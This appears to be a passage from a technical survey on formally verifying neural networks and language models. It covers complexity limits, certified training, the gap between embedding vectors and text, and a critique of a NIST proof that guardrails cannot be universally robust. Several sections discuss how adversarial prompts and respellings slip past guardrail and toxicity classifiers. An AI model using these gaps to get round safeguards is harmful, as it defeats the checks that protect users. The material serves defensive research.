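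A verifier that settled every such specification in polynomial time could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and most researchers doubt that any algorithm can do that. Some certificates may also have to be exponentially long. A counterexample is short and easy to check, but nobody knows how to write a short proof for every true specification.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that the problem stays NP-complete even for narrow networks, with no more than four neurons per layer. It also shows that a network with four neurons per layer can simulate any computer program if its output is repeatedly fed back in as its next input. No algorithm can therefore decide in general whether such a loop ever reaches a forbidden state. Text generation is also a loop, but of a different kind, because its input grows with each pass.

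In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied the problem of deciding whether any input text makes a transformer encoder give a particular output. An encoder reads a whole text and returns one answer. How hard this is to decide depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Network | Assumptions | Is there a counterexample? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, one pass | Exact arithmetic | NP-complete |
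| Width-4 ReLU network in a loop | At most T steps, with T written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| Width-4 ReLU network in a loop | No limit on steps | Undecidable |
| Transformer encoder | Any text length, all attention on the highest-scoring positions, precision not fixed | Undecidable |
| Transformer encoder | Length at most n, with running time measured against n itself | NP-complete |
| Transformer encoder | Any text length, numbers with a fixed number of bits | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

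NEXP and NEXPTIME are two names for the class of problems whose solutions take up to exponential time to check. The hardest of these provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whatever the answer to P versus NP. So the result in the last row rules out a fast exact method for transformers with low-precision numbers, if texts can have any length and the model can encode positions in any way.

Real models have a maximum length and a fixed number of bits, so the undecidability results do not apply to them directly. A computer could in principle try every prompt, but there are far too many to try. Sälzer and colleagues stress that their results concern methods both sound and complete. A sound verifier that sometimes returns "unknown" can still be fast, but unless P equals NP, any fast sound verifier must return "unknown" for some true properties. Better relaxations can make these cases rarer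 but cannot eliminate them.

### What changed in October 2026

NP-hardness alone doesn't imply that a verifier needs exponential time, so researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) to reach that conclusion. Under ETH, as Lance Fortnow states it in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps. The translation above turns a formula into a network of proportional size, so ETH implied that exact verification takes time exponential in the number of neurons in the worst case.

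ETH is false. In late October OpenAI published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in roughly

2^(C·n·log log n / √log n)

steps for some constant C, which eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, found by an internal Claude model. Both companies also produced computer-checked proofs in Lean.

This removes the argument that verification must take exponential time, but it does not make verification easy. P versus NP is still open, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), and the NP-hardness proof did not use ETH. An algorithm can also run in far less than exponential time and still be too slow to be practical. If it takes 2^√n steps, where n is the number of unstable neurons, a network with 10,000 of them would require 2^100, or about 10^30, steps.

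A faster 3-SAT algorithm also would not automatically give a faster verifier. The translation described above turns formulas into networks. To use the new algorithm on a given network, we would have to write the network's arithmetic as a formula, with a Boolean variable for every bit of every intermediate sum. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights, so at 32 bits each the formula would have at least 32 million variables. Even an algorithm that took only 2^(n/100) steps for n variables would need at least 2^320,000 steps. Splitting all 1,000 neurons gives at most 2^1,000 cases, which is still far too many but vastly fewer than 2^320,000.

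The new algorithm is also useless at any input size that could occur in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that it just tries all the possibilities unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has around 2^266 atoms. Fortnow expects that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique behind practical 3-SAT solvers, which records combinations that have already failed. Network verifiers already use this technique. NeuralSAT records combinations of neuron states that can't occur and skips every case that contains them.

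### Memory

Even when the bounds are good and there are few cases, the computation has to fit on the hardware. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to spread it over two 48 GB graphics cards, using two techniques used to train large models.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weights between the cards, along with the matrices that hold the linear bounds. On a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, whose weights take about 4 GB, tensor parallelism reduced peak memory from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB per card. To avoid constant communication between the cards, the method uses intervals for some of the intermediate bounds. This makes the results less precise, and it caused the difference of 792 on the six-layer network. The bounds remain sound, but they are too loose to be useful for a deep network.

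The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the storage. Each card keeps half of every weight matrix, and the cards assemble one full matrix at a time when they need it. Since the arithmetic doesn't change, the bounds are identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34 to 39% on networks with at least 4,096 neurons per layer. (Vorobyov and Ilyushin also report savings of 80 to 90% in the memory used before the calculation starts. Halving the weights can't explain that much, and they put the rest down to extra buffers in the one-card version.)

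These savings disappear with branch and bound, which the best verifiers depend on, because the verifier stores a separate set of adjustable slopes for every case it is working on. For a digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 GB when the verifier processed 4,096 cases at once. Splitting the weights then saved nothing and added 4 MB of overhead. A vision transformer with 75,000 parameters, or 0.3 MB, needed about 1 GB per card.

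By a rough calculation, the slopes alone could take up tens of terabytes of memory for a large language model. Suppose a verifier kept one slope for each of the 7,168 numbers that Kimi K3 carries per token, in each of its 93 layers, for a prompt of 100 tokens. That makes about 67 million slopes. If each of the 160,000 possible next tokens needs its own set, the total is about 10^13 slopes, or 43 terabytes at four bytes each, for a single case. The verifier could save a lot of memory by letting tokens share slopes or by processing them in batches, and large data centres have that much memory. But this count leaves out the products inside attention, and each additional case handled at the same time needs its own slopes.

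Vorobyov and Ilyushin say the next step is to split the slopes across cards. Nothing in the theory prevents this, and they tested only two cards. Memory is an engineering limit that more hardware or better software can raise.

### Worst cases and trained networks

The limits on convex shapes and the hardness results are theorems, so no future tool will overturn them. But they prove only that difficult networks exist, and Mao and colleagues, like Bournez and colleagues, had to construct such networks for their proofs. A trained language model might be much easier to analyze than these networks or just as hard, and nobody has proved which. The measured gaps, such as the factor of 1.5 to 5 between certified radii and attacks, describe particular networks and tools. Better methods can shrink these gaps, as tuned bounds for products did on six-layer transformers.

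The road-picture networks in the 2026 competition suggested that size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The networks of Salman and colleagues are clearer evidence, because they all had 200 neurons and differed only in their training. The exact solver often reached its one-hour limit on networks trained with ordinary methods or on attacked pictures, but it settled every picture on networks trained to be easier to verify.

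## Can networks be trained or designed to be easier to certify?

Certified training computes a proved bound on the loss at every training step and adjusts the weights to lower that bound. The networks on which Salman and colleagues' solver reached a verdict for every image were trained this way. Certified training is slower because the verifier runs at every step. A designer can also choose an architecture whose operations suit a particular abstract domain.

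### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which is small when the correct class scores well above the others. Suppose a picture of a cat gets a score of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". With the usual cross-entropy formula, the loss is

log(1 + e^(1 − 3)) = 0.13.

Now let every pixel change by up to ε, and suppose interval bounds put the cat score between 1.5 and 4.5 and the dog score between 0 and 2. The worst combination is 1.5 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", which gives a loss of

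log(1 + e^(2 − 1.5)) = 0.97.

No allowed perturbation can cause a larger loss. If training brings this number below log 2 (about 0.69), the cat score is always higher and the picture is certified.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the original recipe, which Sven Gowal and colleagues published in 2019. It minimises

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (worst-case loss).

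The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 0, while ε grows to its final value. With κ at 0.5, the loss in the example is 0.55. Increasing ε gradually keeps training stable, and in the original version it took hundreds of passes through the training data. *BernBRS* (2026) uses an adaptive schedule instead. It starts at a tenth of the target ε and, after each pass, multiplies ε by 1.25 if certified accuracy is at least 80% and by 0.8 otherwise. Reaching the target therefore takes at least 11 passes.

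### What changes inside the network

Certified training can make a network easier to verify without changing what it computes. In the earlier example, intervals gave (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) a range twice as wide as the true one. A network that adds x1 + x1 instead computes the same function, and its intervals are exact. The ordinary training loss is the same for both networks, but the worst-case loss that certified training computes from the intervals is lower for the second.

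The worst-case loss also favours small weights, because every unnecessary weight widens the intervals.

Training can also favour neurons that stay off. If a ReLU's input lies between −3 and 1, its output lies between 0 and 1. Lowering the bias by 1 moves the input to between −4 and 0, so the output is always 0 and the neuron is stable.

In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured how much certified training tightens interval bounds for small text classifiers. For ordinarily trained models, the interval bound on how much a tiny perturbation could lower the winning margin was 508 to 178,000 times the true value. After certified training, it was only 1.65 to 2.01 times the true value.

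The restrictions on the weights also limit what a network can learn. Singh and colleagues report that proofs for certifiably trained networks do not depend on spurious input features but also leave out some meaningful ones.

### The cost in accuracy

Pure interval training restricts the network so much that newer methods combine it with adversarial training, which trains on perturbations found by an attack. The loss under attack is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, and the interval loss is an upper bound. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two. SABR computes intervals only for a small box around the perturbed input found by the attack. With either method, the training loss is no longer a proven upper bound, but the certificates remain valid because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

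Two 2026 methods add a teacher, a network that has already had adversarial training. CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), trains the new network to reproduce the teacher's internal features. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), trains it to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities under attack.

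The table gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small photographs and TinyImageNet has 200. Each fraction is the largest change allowed per pixel.

| Method | Source | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 80.2 / 64.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
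| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.6 / 64.4 | 55.2 / 35.1 | 43.9 / 27.6 |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| SortNet | Melis and colleagues | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 |

These numbers are probably too high, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's common practice of tuning the training settings on the test images. When they tuned on separate images for CIFAR-10, the results were almost always worse. At 8/255, the newer methods have hardly improved on well-tuned interval training. AD-CERT leads it by about half a percentage point, which is as small as the differences Kaulen and colleagues attributed to chance.

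SortNet does better at 8/255 because it is designed to be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that if no input changes by more than ε, no output score does either. One ordinary run can therefore certify a prediction if the winning score leads by more than 2ε. But SortNet is well behind the best methods at the smaller perturbations.

Melis and colleagues' certifiable networks have lower standard accuracy than their teachers. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the teacher classified 88.7% of the images correctly and withstood a strong attack on 72.4%, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The AD-CERT network, which has the same architecture, was certified on 65.1%, and its standard accuracy was 9.5 points lower than the teacher's. The loss was 19.9 points at 8/255 and 6.7 on TinyImageNet. The teachers were adversarially trained, which usually lowers accuracy too, so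 the loss compared with ordinary training is probably larger. On a version of ImageNet with small images, De Palma's method reached 28.6% standard and 14.1% certified accuracy.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

The best methods still train with intervals, even though intervals give the loosest bounds. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same digit classifier with several relaxations. They could certify 86.8% of the test pictures with intervals, compared with 70.2% with CROWN and 69.8% with DeepZ.

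They also proved that with a perfect training algorithm, the best result from a strictly tighter relaxation would never be worse than the best from a looser one. So the difficulty is finding good weights. Training moves the weights in small steps in whichever direction lowers the loss locally, which works badly if the loss jumps or has many dips.

CROWN's loss does jump. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, give an example with one neuron,

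y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1.

For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum of y is 1, and interval analysis gives this value. DeepPoly and CROWN also give 1 when w is at most 0, because they use a lower line of slope 0. When w is positive, they switch to a line of slope 1, and the lower bound drops to w. At w = 0.2 the bound is 0.2, and following its gradient would raise w, even though lowering w to 0 would bring the bound back to 1.

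Balauca and colleagues smooth out such jumps by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights. On a small digit classifier with perturbations of 0.1, this raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, just above the 91.2% from ordinary interval training. A version that needs less computation averages the slopes at two randomly changed settings of the weights. On a CIFAR-10 network with 1.25 million parameters and perturbations of 2/255, it reached 59.3% certified accuracy, compared with 56.4% for MTL-IBP.

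Training with tight bounds can produce better networks, at least for small perturbations. At a perturbation size of 8/255, smoothed DeepPoly training still did worse than ordinary interval training. The bounds also take too long to compute for the standard 17-million-parameter network, and interval-based methods on that network do better than smoothed training on the smaller one.

### Training against word substitutions

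In 2019, Robin Jia and colleagues applied interval training to text, as did Po-Sen Huang and colleagues in separate work. Both groups wanted a classifier whose answer provably stays the same when an attacker replaces words. Xie and Alanwar use a version that gives each word the smallest box containing its embedding and those of up to eight similar words.

Xie and Alanwar trained classifiers of film reviews in this way. With ordinary training, their models had 85.8 to 90.8% accuracy but no certificates against substitutions. A first attempt at interval training certified 38.5 to 59% of the reviews, but accuracy fell to 62 to 68%. A gentler schedule for increasing the perturbation, based on Jia's, brought the accuracy of one type of model back to about 84%, so the speed of the increase matters for text too.

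### Matching the architecture to intervals

The main subject of Xie and Alanwar's paper is text of unlimited length. They study models that read tokens in order and keep a state of fixed size, instead of looking back at all earlier tokens as attention does. In Mamba and two similar designs, each number h in the state follows the rule

new h = a·h + u,

where a is at least 0 and below 1. Neither a nor u depends on h.

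Intervals suit this rule because a is never negative, so nothing cancels from one step to the next. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and u between 0.9 and 1.1 at every step, then after many tokens h can lie anywhere between 1.5 and 2.75, and interval arithmetic finds exactly this range. Xie and Alanwar prove in general that repeating the step loses no precision once the ranges of a and u are known. Intervals can still lose precision in computing those ranges.

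A state that rotates is different. In one of their examples, the rule multiplies a pair of numbers by

0.6 · (1, 1; −1, 1),

where the semicolon separates the rows. This shrinks the pair's length by about 15% at each step, but intervals drop the minus sign and grow by about 20%. After 100 tokens, the intervals reach about 200 million times the size of the perturbation, while the true state never exceeds five times. Disks do not have this problem, because a rotated disk is still a disk. Older recurrent networks such as LSTMs can also have growing intervals around a shrinking state.

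The main theorem shows that, for Mamba-like models, one computation can certify that the answer stays the same however many times a passage is repeated before a document, even if the attacker perturbs each copy differently. The verifier finds a range that the state can never leave, uses it to bound the inputs to the next layer, and finally runs the intervals over the document. The running time does not depend on the number of copies. The range must include the starting state of 0 as well as the states after many copies, so in the example it must cover at least 0 to 2.75. A tighter version applies only in the limit of infinitely many copies, not to any finite number.

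The experiments used models with two layers and vectors of 64 numbers. For the ordinarily trained Mamba-like models, lengthening the preceding text from 256 to 4,096 tokens barely loosened the intervals. For a rotating model, the intervals were too loose by a factor of about 10^65 even with no preceding text, while disks on the same weights were too loose by a factor of 5,200 to 6,200.

A certificate that holds for every number of copies is much harder to get. Even with perturbations of one hundred-millionth, certification succeeded on at most 0.5% of documents for any ordinarily trained model. Certified training on documents of normal length may not fix this, because it can leave slow parts of the state uncontrolled. In Mamba, if a is the fraction of the state kept at each token, each new input is scaled by roughly 1 − a. With a = 0.9999, the state moves only 5% of the way to its final level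 in 512 tokens, so it has little effect on the training loss, but over unlimited text it moves all the way.

Xie and Alanwar therefore added the bound for every number of copies to the training loss and limited how long the state could retain information. One simplified recurrent model, minGRU, then reached 83.7% accuracy and had certificates for every number of copies on 72.2% of documents. Mamba kept 99% of its certificates, but its accuracy fell below 78% in two of three training runs.

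This success is partly due to forgetting, since these models retained no detectable trace of a document after 4,096 more words. Forgetting makes a model easier to protect from old text but less useful for long documents. The theorem is also of little use for varied text. A version covering any sequence of tokens from a chosen set worked on 75.7 to 85.5% of documents when the set had one token, but on none when it had eight.

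### Language-model pretraining

None of these certified networks is a pretrained language model. The standard image network has about 17 million parameters, and GPT-2 small is seven times as large. Training with both losses would also take roughly three times as much computation, not counting any attacks, because an interval pass takes about as much as two ordinary passes.

Estimating how much capability a language model would lose requires extrapolation. In Melis and colleagues' comparisons on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, certified training multiplied the error rate by 1.1 to 1.8. The minGRU film-review model's error rate was higher than that of the ordinarily trained models by a factor in about the same range. A language model that gets each step of a task wrong 1% of the time, with independent errors, completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time. If certified training raised its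 error rate by the same factors, that would fall to between 33% and 16%.

The actual loss of accuracy could be larger, because a language model chooses among perhaps 160,000 tokens instead of 2, 10 or 200 classes. It could also be smaller if a large model has spare capacity, or if the training covers only a few narrow properties.

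## Which safety properties can be stated over open-ended language?

Certified training, like verification, needs a specification. Writing one for language is easy when the property is narrow, such as requiring that a film review keep its label when one word's embedding moves slightly. Specifying the properties people most want from a language model, such as never helping anyone cause serious harm, is much harder. The table lists properties from narrowest to broadest.

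| Property | Input set | Output condition | Has anyone certified it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small embedding changes | All vectors within a distance r of one text's embeddings | Same class | Yes, for small classifiers |
| Word substitutions | One text, with any word replaced by a synonym from a list | Same class | Yes, for small classifiers |
| Paraphrases | A box around the vectors of some paraphrases | Same class | Yes, for a small classifier that follows a sentence encoder |
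| Gender words | One description of a person, with any gender words | Same income prediction | Yes, for 45 of 50 sentences on an 8-layer model |
| Toxic words | One toxic comment, with similar toxic words swapped in | Still flagged as toxic | Yes, for 25 of 50 sentences on a 3-layer model |
| Next token | All vectors close to one prompt's embeddings | Same most probable token | Only with sampled error terms, on GPT-2 small |
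| Whole answer | One prompt | A score computed from the answer stays within a limit | Only for the likeliest continuations |
| No help with serious harm | Every possible conversation | No agreed definition | No |

### The gap between vectors and words

A verifier works on vectors rather than the text people write, and almost no vector corresponds to a token. BERT-tiny, for example, maps its 30,522 tokens to isolated points in a 128-dimensional space. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) calls this mismatch the embedding gap.

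Zhang and colleagues allowed perturbations of 0.001 to 0.002, only 3 to 7% of the distance between the two closest tokens in BERT-tiny, so a ball of this size around a token's embedding contains no other token. The only text that a certificate for the ball covers is therefore the original sentence, which could have been checked by running the model once. The certificate is more informative about attackers who can change the vectors directly, which is the kind Zhang and colleagues have in mind, but someone who uses a chatbot through a website can only send text.

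A larger region would contain more text, but it is harder to verify. Casadio and colleagues measured this trade-off on a classifier that decides whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. They drew a cube around the vector of each of 3,400 such questions. When the cubes extended 0.005 in every direction, an abstract interpretation tool certified 89% of them. When they extended 0.05, it certified none. For a second classifier, which recognises medical questions, the rate fell from 98% to 5%. The vectors have 30 entries, so the larger cubes have 10^30 times the volume of the smaller ones.

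Nearly all the vectors in that volume correspond to no sentence. This does not make a certificate wrong, but the verifier has to prove the condition for those vectors too, and a single one may make the proof fail.

### Substitutions and paraphrases

Listing the allowed substitutions makes the property one about text again. If a 20-word sentence has eight allowed synonyms for each word, every position has nine options, which gives 9^20, or about 10^19, variants. Testing a million of them per second would take about 385,000 years. A verifier can instead cover all the variants with one shape, as DeepT and the interval-trained text classifiers of 2019 did.

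The certificate covers only the words on the list, and someone has to decide which words belong there. Small edits can also change a text's meaning. Casadio and colleagues gave up adding negations to their medical questions because "pain when straightening knee" and "no pain when straightening knee" need different answers. A classifier that treated those two alike would satisfy a robustness specification and still be wrong. They also mention a related specification by Johannes Welbl and colleagues, which requires that deleting words from a text not make the model more confident in its answer.

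Casadio and colleagues chose the question of whether a user is talking to a machine, because proposed laws would require chatbots to admit that they are not human. Users might write "Are you a Robot?" or "Am i texting to a real human?", and a chatbot that fails to recognize the question may break the law. Since no list can include every phrasing, Casadio and colleagues used boxes around the vectors of generated variants, as in the safeNLP problems. The boxes were easier to verify than cubes and contained more paraphrases that had not been used to build them.

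A box drawn around the vectors of known paraphrases can still miss most new ones. Suppose the box surrounds the vectors of seven versions of a question, each with 30 entries. In any one entry, an eighth version has a 6 in 8 chance of falling between the lowest and highest of the other seven. If the entries varied independently, the chance that all 30 fell inside the box would be 0.75^30, or about 1 in 5,600. Real paraphrases resemble each other, so the true chance is higher, but each additional entry gives a new vector another way to fall outside.

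A box can also contain sentences that do not belong in it. Casadio and colleagues asked a chatbot to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and got a question about whether the reader enjoys having a conversation with someone, which is no longer a question about being human. If the new question's vector lies in a certified box, the certificate guarantees that the model will answer it wrongly.

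Zhang and colleagues feed paraphrases directly into the transformer, so their analysis does not depend on a separate sentence encoder. Their region contains the vectors of five paraphrases and everything between them, and it is up to 3,500 times as wide as their usual ball. All five paraphrases must have the same number of tokens, and the analysis covers only attention in the first layer of BERT-tiny. It certified the most-attended token in 43 to 57% of cases for one head and 0 to 57% for the other, depending on the set of paraphrases.

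### Gender words and toxic words

Another way to close the gap is to move the words' embeddings instead of widening the region. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2026) did this for a model that reads a description of a person from US census data and predicts whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The prediction should stay the same whichever gender words the description contains.

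They first trained the embeddings on pairs of words. For two words at distance d, the loss is

α·d if the words should be treated alike, and max(0, m − d) if they should not.

Training therefore pulls "man" and "woman" together and pushes unrelated words at least m apart. Chen and colleagues then fixed the embeddings, trained the rest of the transformer, and used zonotopes to find each sentence's certified radius. If that radius is at least the greatest distance between the gender words, the certificate covers every combination of those words. After training, the greatest distance was only 0.0003.

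The 8-layer and 10-layer models both predicted income with 88% accuracy, but the 8-layer model got certificates for 90% of 50 sentences and the 10-layer model for only 12%. Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether the deeper model is less fair or just harder to verify. They considered leaving gender words out of the data, but this lowered the 8-layer model's accuracy to 82%.

The certificate does not cover other clues to gender. A model that predicts a low income for every nurse could pass, even if most nurses in the data are women. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which models picked up bias from such clues after gender itself was removed. A model could do the same when the gender words are kept but made interchangeable.

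Their second test used a 3-layer model that flags toxic comments. The model reached 95% accuracy, and they obtained certificates for half of the 50 sentences. Each toxic word could be replaced by any of its 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding space, which are often not synonyms and are sometimes fragments of words. The examples include "gay" as a toxic term, with "bi" as a neighbour, so the property partly encodes a prejudice in the word list. A certificate does not apply if a respelled insult splits into a different number of tokens, so certificates may not stop users who respell insults, although Chen and colleagues suggest they would.

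### From one token to a whole answer

Unlike a classifier, which runs once, a model that generates text feeds each chosen token back in as input, so a small uncertainty can lead to two different texts. Suppose a verifier cannot rule out that a perturbation changes the next token from "safe" to "dangerous". The embeddings of the two words are far apart, so the verifier must either follow each continuation separately or use a region that contains both vectors and the empty space between them. With two possible tokens at every step, a 300-token reply has 2^300, or about 10^90, possible versions.

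If the verifier can prove that the next token stays the same, that token adds no uncertainty of its own, but the proof has to succeed at every step. In the GPT-2 tests, 49 of 50 prompts passed the next-token check at the smallest perturbation. If each token of a 300-token reply passed independently at that rate, the whole reply would pass about 0.2% of the time. Requiring the same reply word for word is also stricter than most users need, since a differently worded reply could be just as good.

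Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so, rounding aside, a system that samples from all tokens can produce any text. A specification that forbids some text outright is therefore false, and no verifier can prove it. Either the system has to exclude tokens before it samples, or the specification has to limit the probability of the forbidden text.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) states properties of whole answers in terms of such probabilities. The user supplies a function that turns a text into a number, for example by counting gendered words or measuring similarity to a copyrighted text. The paper's tool, LLMCHECKER, starts from one prompt. At each step it follows the most probable tokens, adding them until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold or their number reaches a maximum, and groups the remaining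 tokens into a single outcome called "rest". A standard program for analysing random processes then computes, for instance, how likely the answer is to contain biased text.

For Google's Gemma model, three tokens on average covered 90% of the probability at a step. Three options per step give 59,049 texts after ten tokens. If each step covers exactly 90%, those texts account for only 35% of the total probability, and the share falls as the answer gets longer. The calculation is exact for the texts it includes, but it leaves out unlikely texts, which might include a rare and serious failure. It also applies to only one prompt, and Gross and colleagues found that replacing a word with a synonym could change the result significantly.

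### Defining harm

The input set for "never helps anyone cause serious harm" is easy to state, since it is every conversation the model can accept. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10^4701 prompts of 1,000 tokens, but that number is not an obstacle in itself. The property lacks an output condition, which would be a function that determines whether a reply is harmful.

A function that judges whether a reply is harmful would need more than the reply. A list of household chemicals that give off poisonous gas when mixed is a safety warning to most readers and an instruction to a few, and no condition on the text alone can separate the two. The request may not reveal the purpose either. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the example of someone asking how people break the encryption that banks use, which could be out of historical or academic interest or in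 preparation for a crime. An attacker can also spread a request over several messages that each look harmless. Whether harm follows also depends on what the reader already knows and later does, which the model cannot observe.

The field's standard file format does not help with this, because its conditions are arithmetic relations between numbers. Ladner and colleagues describe a new version, released in 2026, that also allows nonlinear conditions and several networks in one specification. In principle, a specification could then use one network to define harm for another. Many companies already run guardrail classifiers, which are networks that score prompts or replies and block those above a threshold. A specification could require that no reply from the language model scores above the threshold. This requirement would be precise, but a model certified to meet it could still produce any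 harmful reply that the classifier fails to recognise.

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) built three toxicity classifiers from BERT, GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and looked for such failures in them. They defined harm by 10,000 toxic texts. For each text they recorded the vector just before the classifier's last layer, then drew boxes around these vectors. The specification was that every vector in a box scores above the threshold.

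The last layer turns a weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function. The score always rises with the sum, so checking the corner with the lowest sum is enough. Suppose the sum is 2·x1 − x2 and two toxic texts are at (1, 0) and (3, 4). Both have a sum of 2 and a score of 0.88. But the box around them also contains (1, 4), where the sum is −2 and the score is 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the box fails although both texts pass.

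No classifier passed the test, with either one large box or several smaller ones. Empty space in the boxes was one reason, but some of the 10,000 toxic texts also scored only 0.002 to 0.070, well below the thresholds of 0.37 to 0.80. The single large box contains all of these texts, so the property was false for it and a better verifier would not have helped. On an ordinary test, by contrast, the Llama classifier got 98.5% of 200 texts right.

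Lowering the threshold catches more toxic texts but also blocks more harmless ones. Kezins and colleagues lowered it until the BERT classifier caught all 100 toxic texts in the test set. Their reported accuracy implies that it then also flagged 59 of the 100 harmless texts. The GPT-2 classifier flagged 83 of them.

Their boxes also show that a collection of examples defines harm poorly. A single box built from 9,900 toxic texts contained 83% of new toxic texts for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama. Llama's vectors have 4,096 entries, while GPT-2's have 768. The calculation used above for seven paraphrases predicts 86% for GPT-2 and 44% for Llama, so the number of dimensions explains much of the difference. The definition also excludes kinds of harm absent from the examples, such as help with weapons. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs cover only the last layer.

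### The NIST proof

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". Vassilev, a NIST scientist, had published the proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May, in the same paper as the encryption example. The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

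The main theorem assumes unlimited prompt length and computing power. An organisation's policy blocks an infinite set of prompts, because putting a harmless sentence in front of a blocked prompt makes a longer prompt that is also blocked. The guardrails act as a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify.

Vassilev then considers statements of the form "every program that prints x is longer than n bits", where x is a blocked prompt. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so the statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of one such statement. A program could then search all blocked prompts and possible proofs, and print the first x for which it finds a valid proof. This program needs about log2(n) bits to store n, plus a fixed number of bits for the rest. For large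 n it is much shorter than n bits, yet it prints x, which contradicts the statement. So the checker can't verify any such statement once n is large enough.

This argument is a known form of Gödel's theorem, due to Gregory Chaitin. But the unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful or whether a guardrail stops it. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy therefore does not follow. For example, a policy that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb" has an infinite blocked set, and the theorem applies to it. Yet a one-line program can enforce that policy without error, and without computing how short a program could print the prompt. The prompt x in the proof is also one that the policy blocks by definition.

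Vassilev gives a second version for real models, whose prompts have a maximum length, so n cannot grow without limit. A program can print any prompt by containing it, so once n is somewhat larger than the longest prompt, the statement is false for every prompt. The theorem then holds only because a checker does not accept false statements. For smaller n, the contradiction requires a search program of at most n bits, and that program has to contain the checker. A prompt of a million tokens takes up about 4 megabytes, while a guardrail with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes, so a search program containing that guardrail is far too long to produce the contradiction.

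The theorem therefore does not rule out certificates for precisely defined safeguards. The halting problem does not rule them out either, because an analyser may also answer "uncertain", as a reply to the forum post *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* points out.

NIST advises continually searching for new attacks and updating guardrails, and planning to limit damage and recover quickly. This advice is sensible even without the theorem, because attackers keep finding prompts that work. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents had a nearly perfect success rate.

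### Rules narrow enough to prove

Developers can avoid defining harm by certifying a component rather than the whole system, such as the classifier that detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. When it detects the question, ordinary code can send a fixed reply saying that they are, without using the language model. The certificate does not cover paraphrases outside the certified boxes, or a later message in which the language model says it is human.

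The format of an answer is even easier to guarantee. Suppose a medical assistant may answer only "urgent", "routine" or "unclear". If the software sets the probability of every other continuation to zero before sampling, the answer has the right format for all 10^4701 prompts, without any analysis of the network. The answer can still be wrong, for example "routine" for a heart attack.

Fixed rules can also govern actions. If a program between an AI agent and a bank rejects every transfer above €100, the limit holds whatever the model generates. The limit applies to each transfer, so ten transfers of €99 would pass unless another rule limits the total. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) includes certificates that state what must be true before an agent acts and what will be true afterward.

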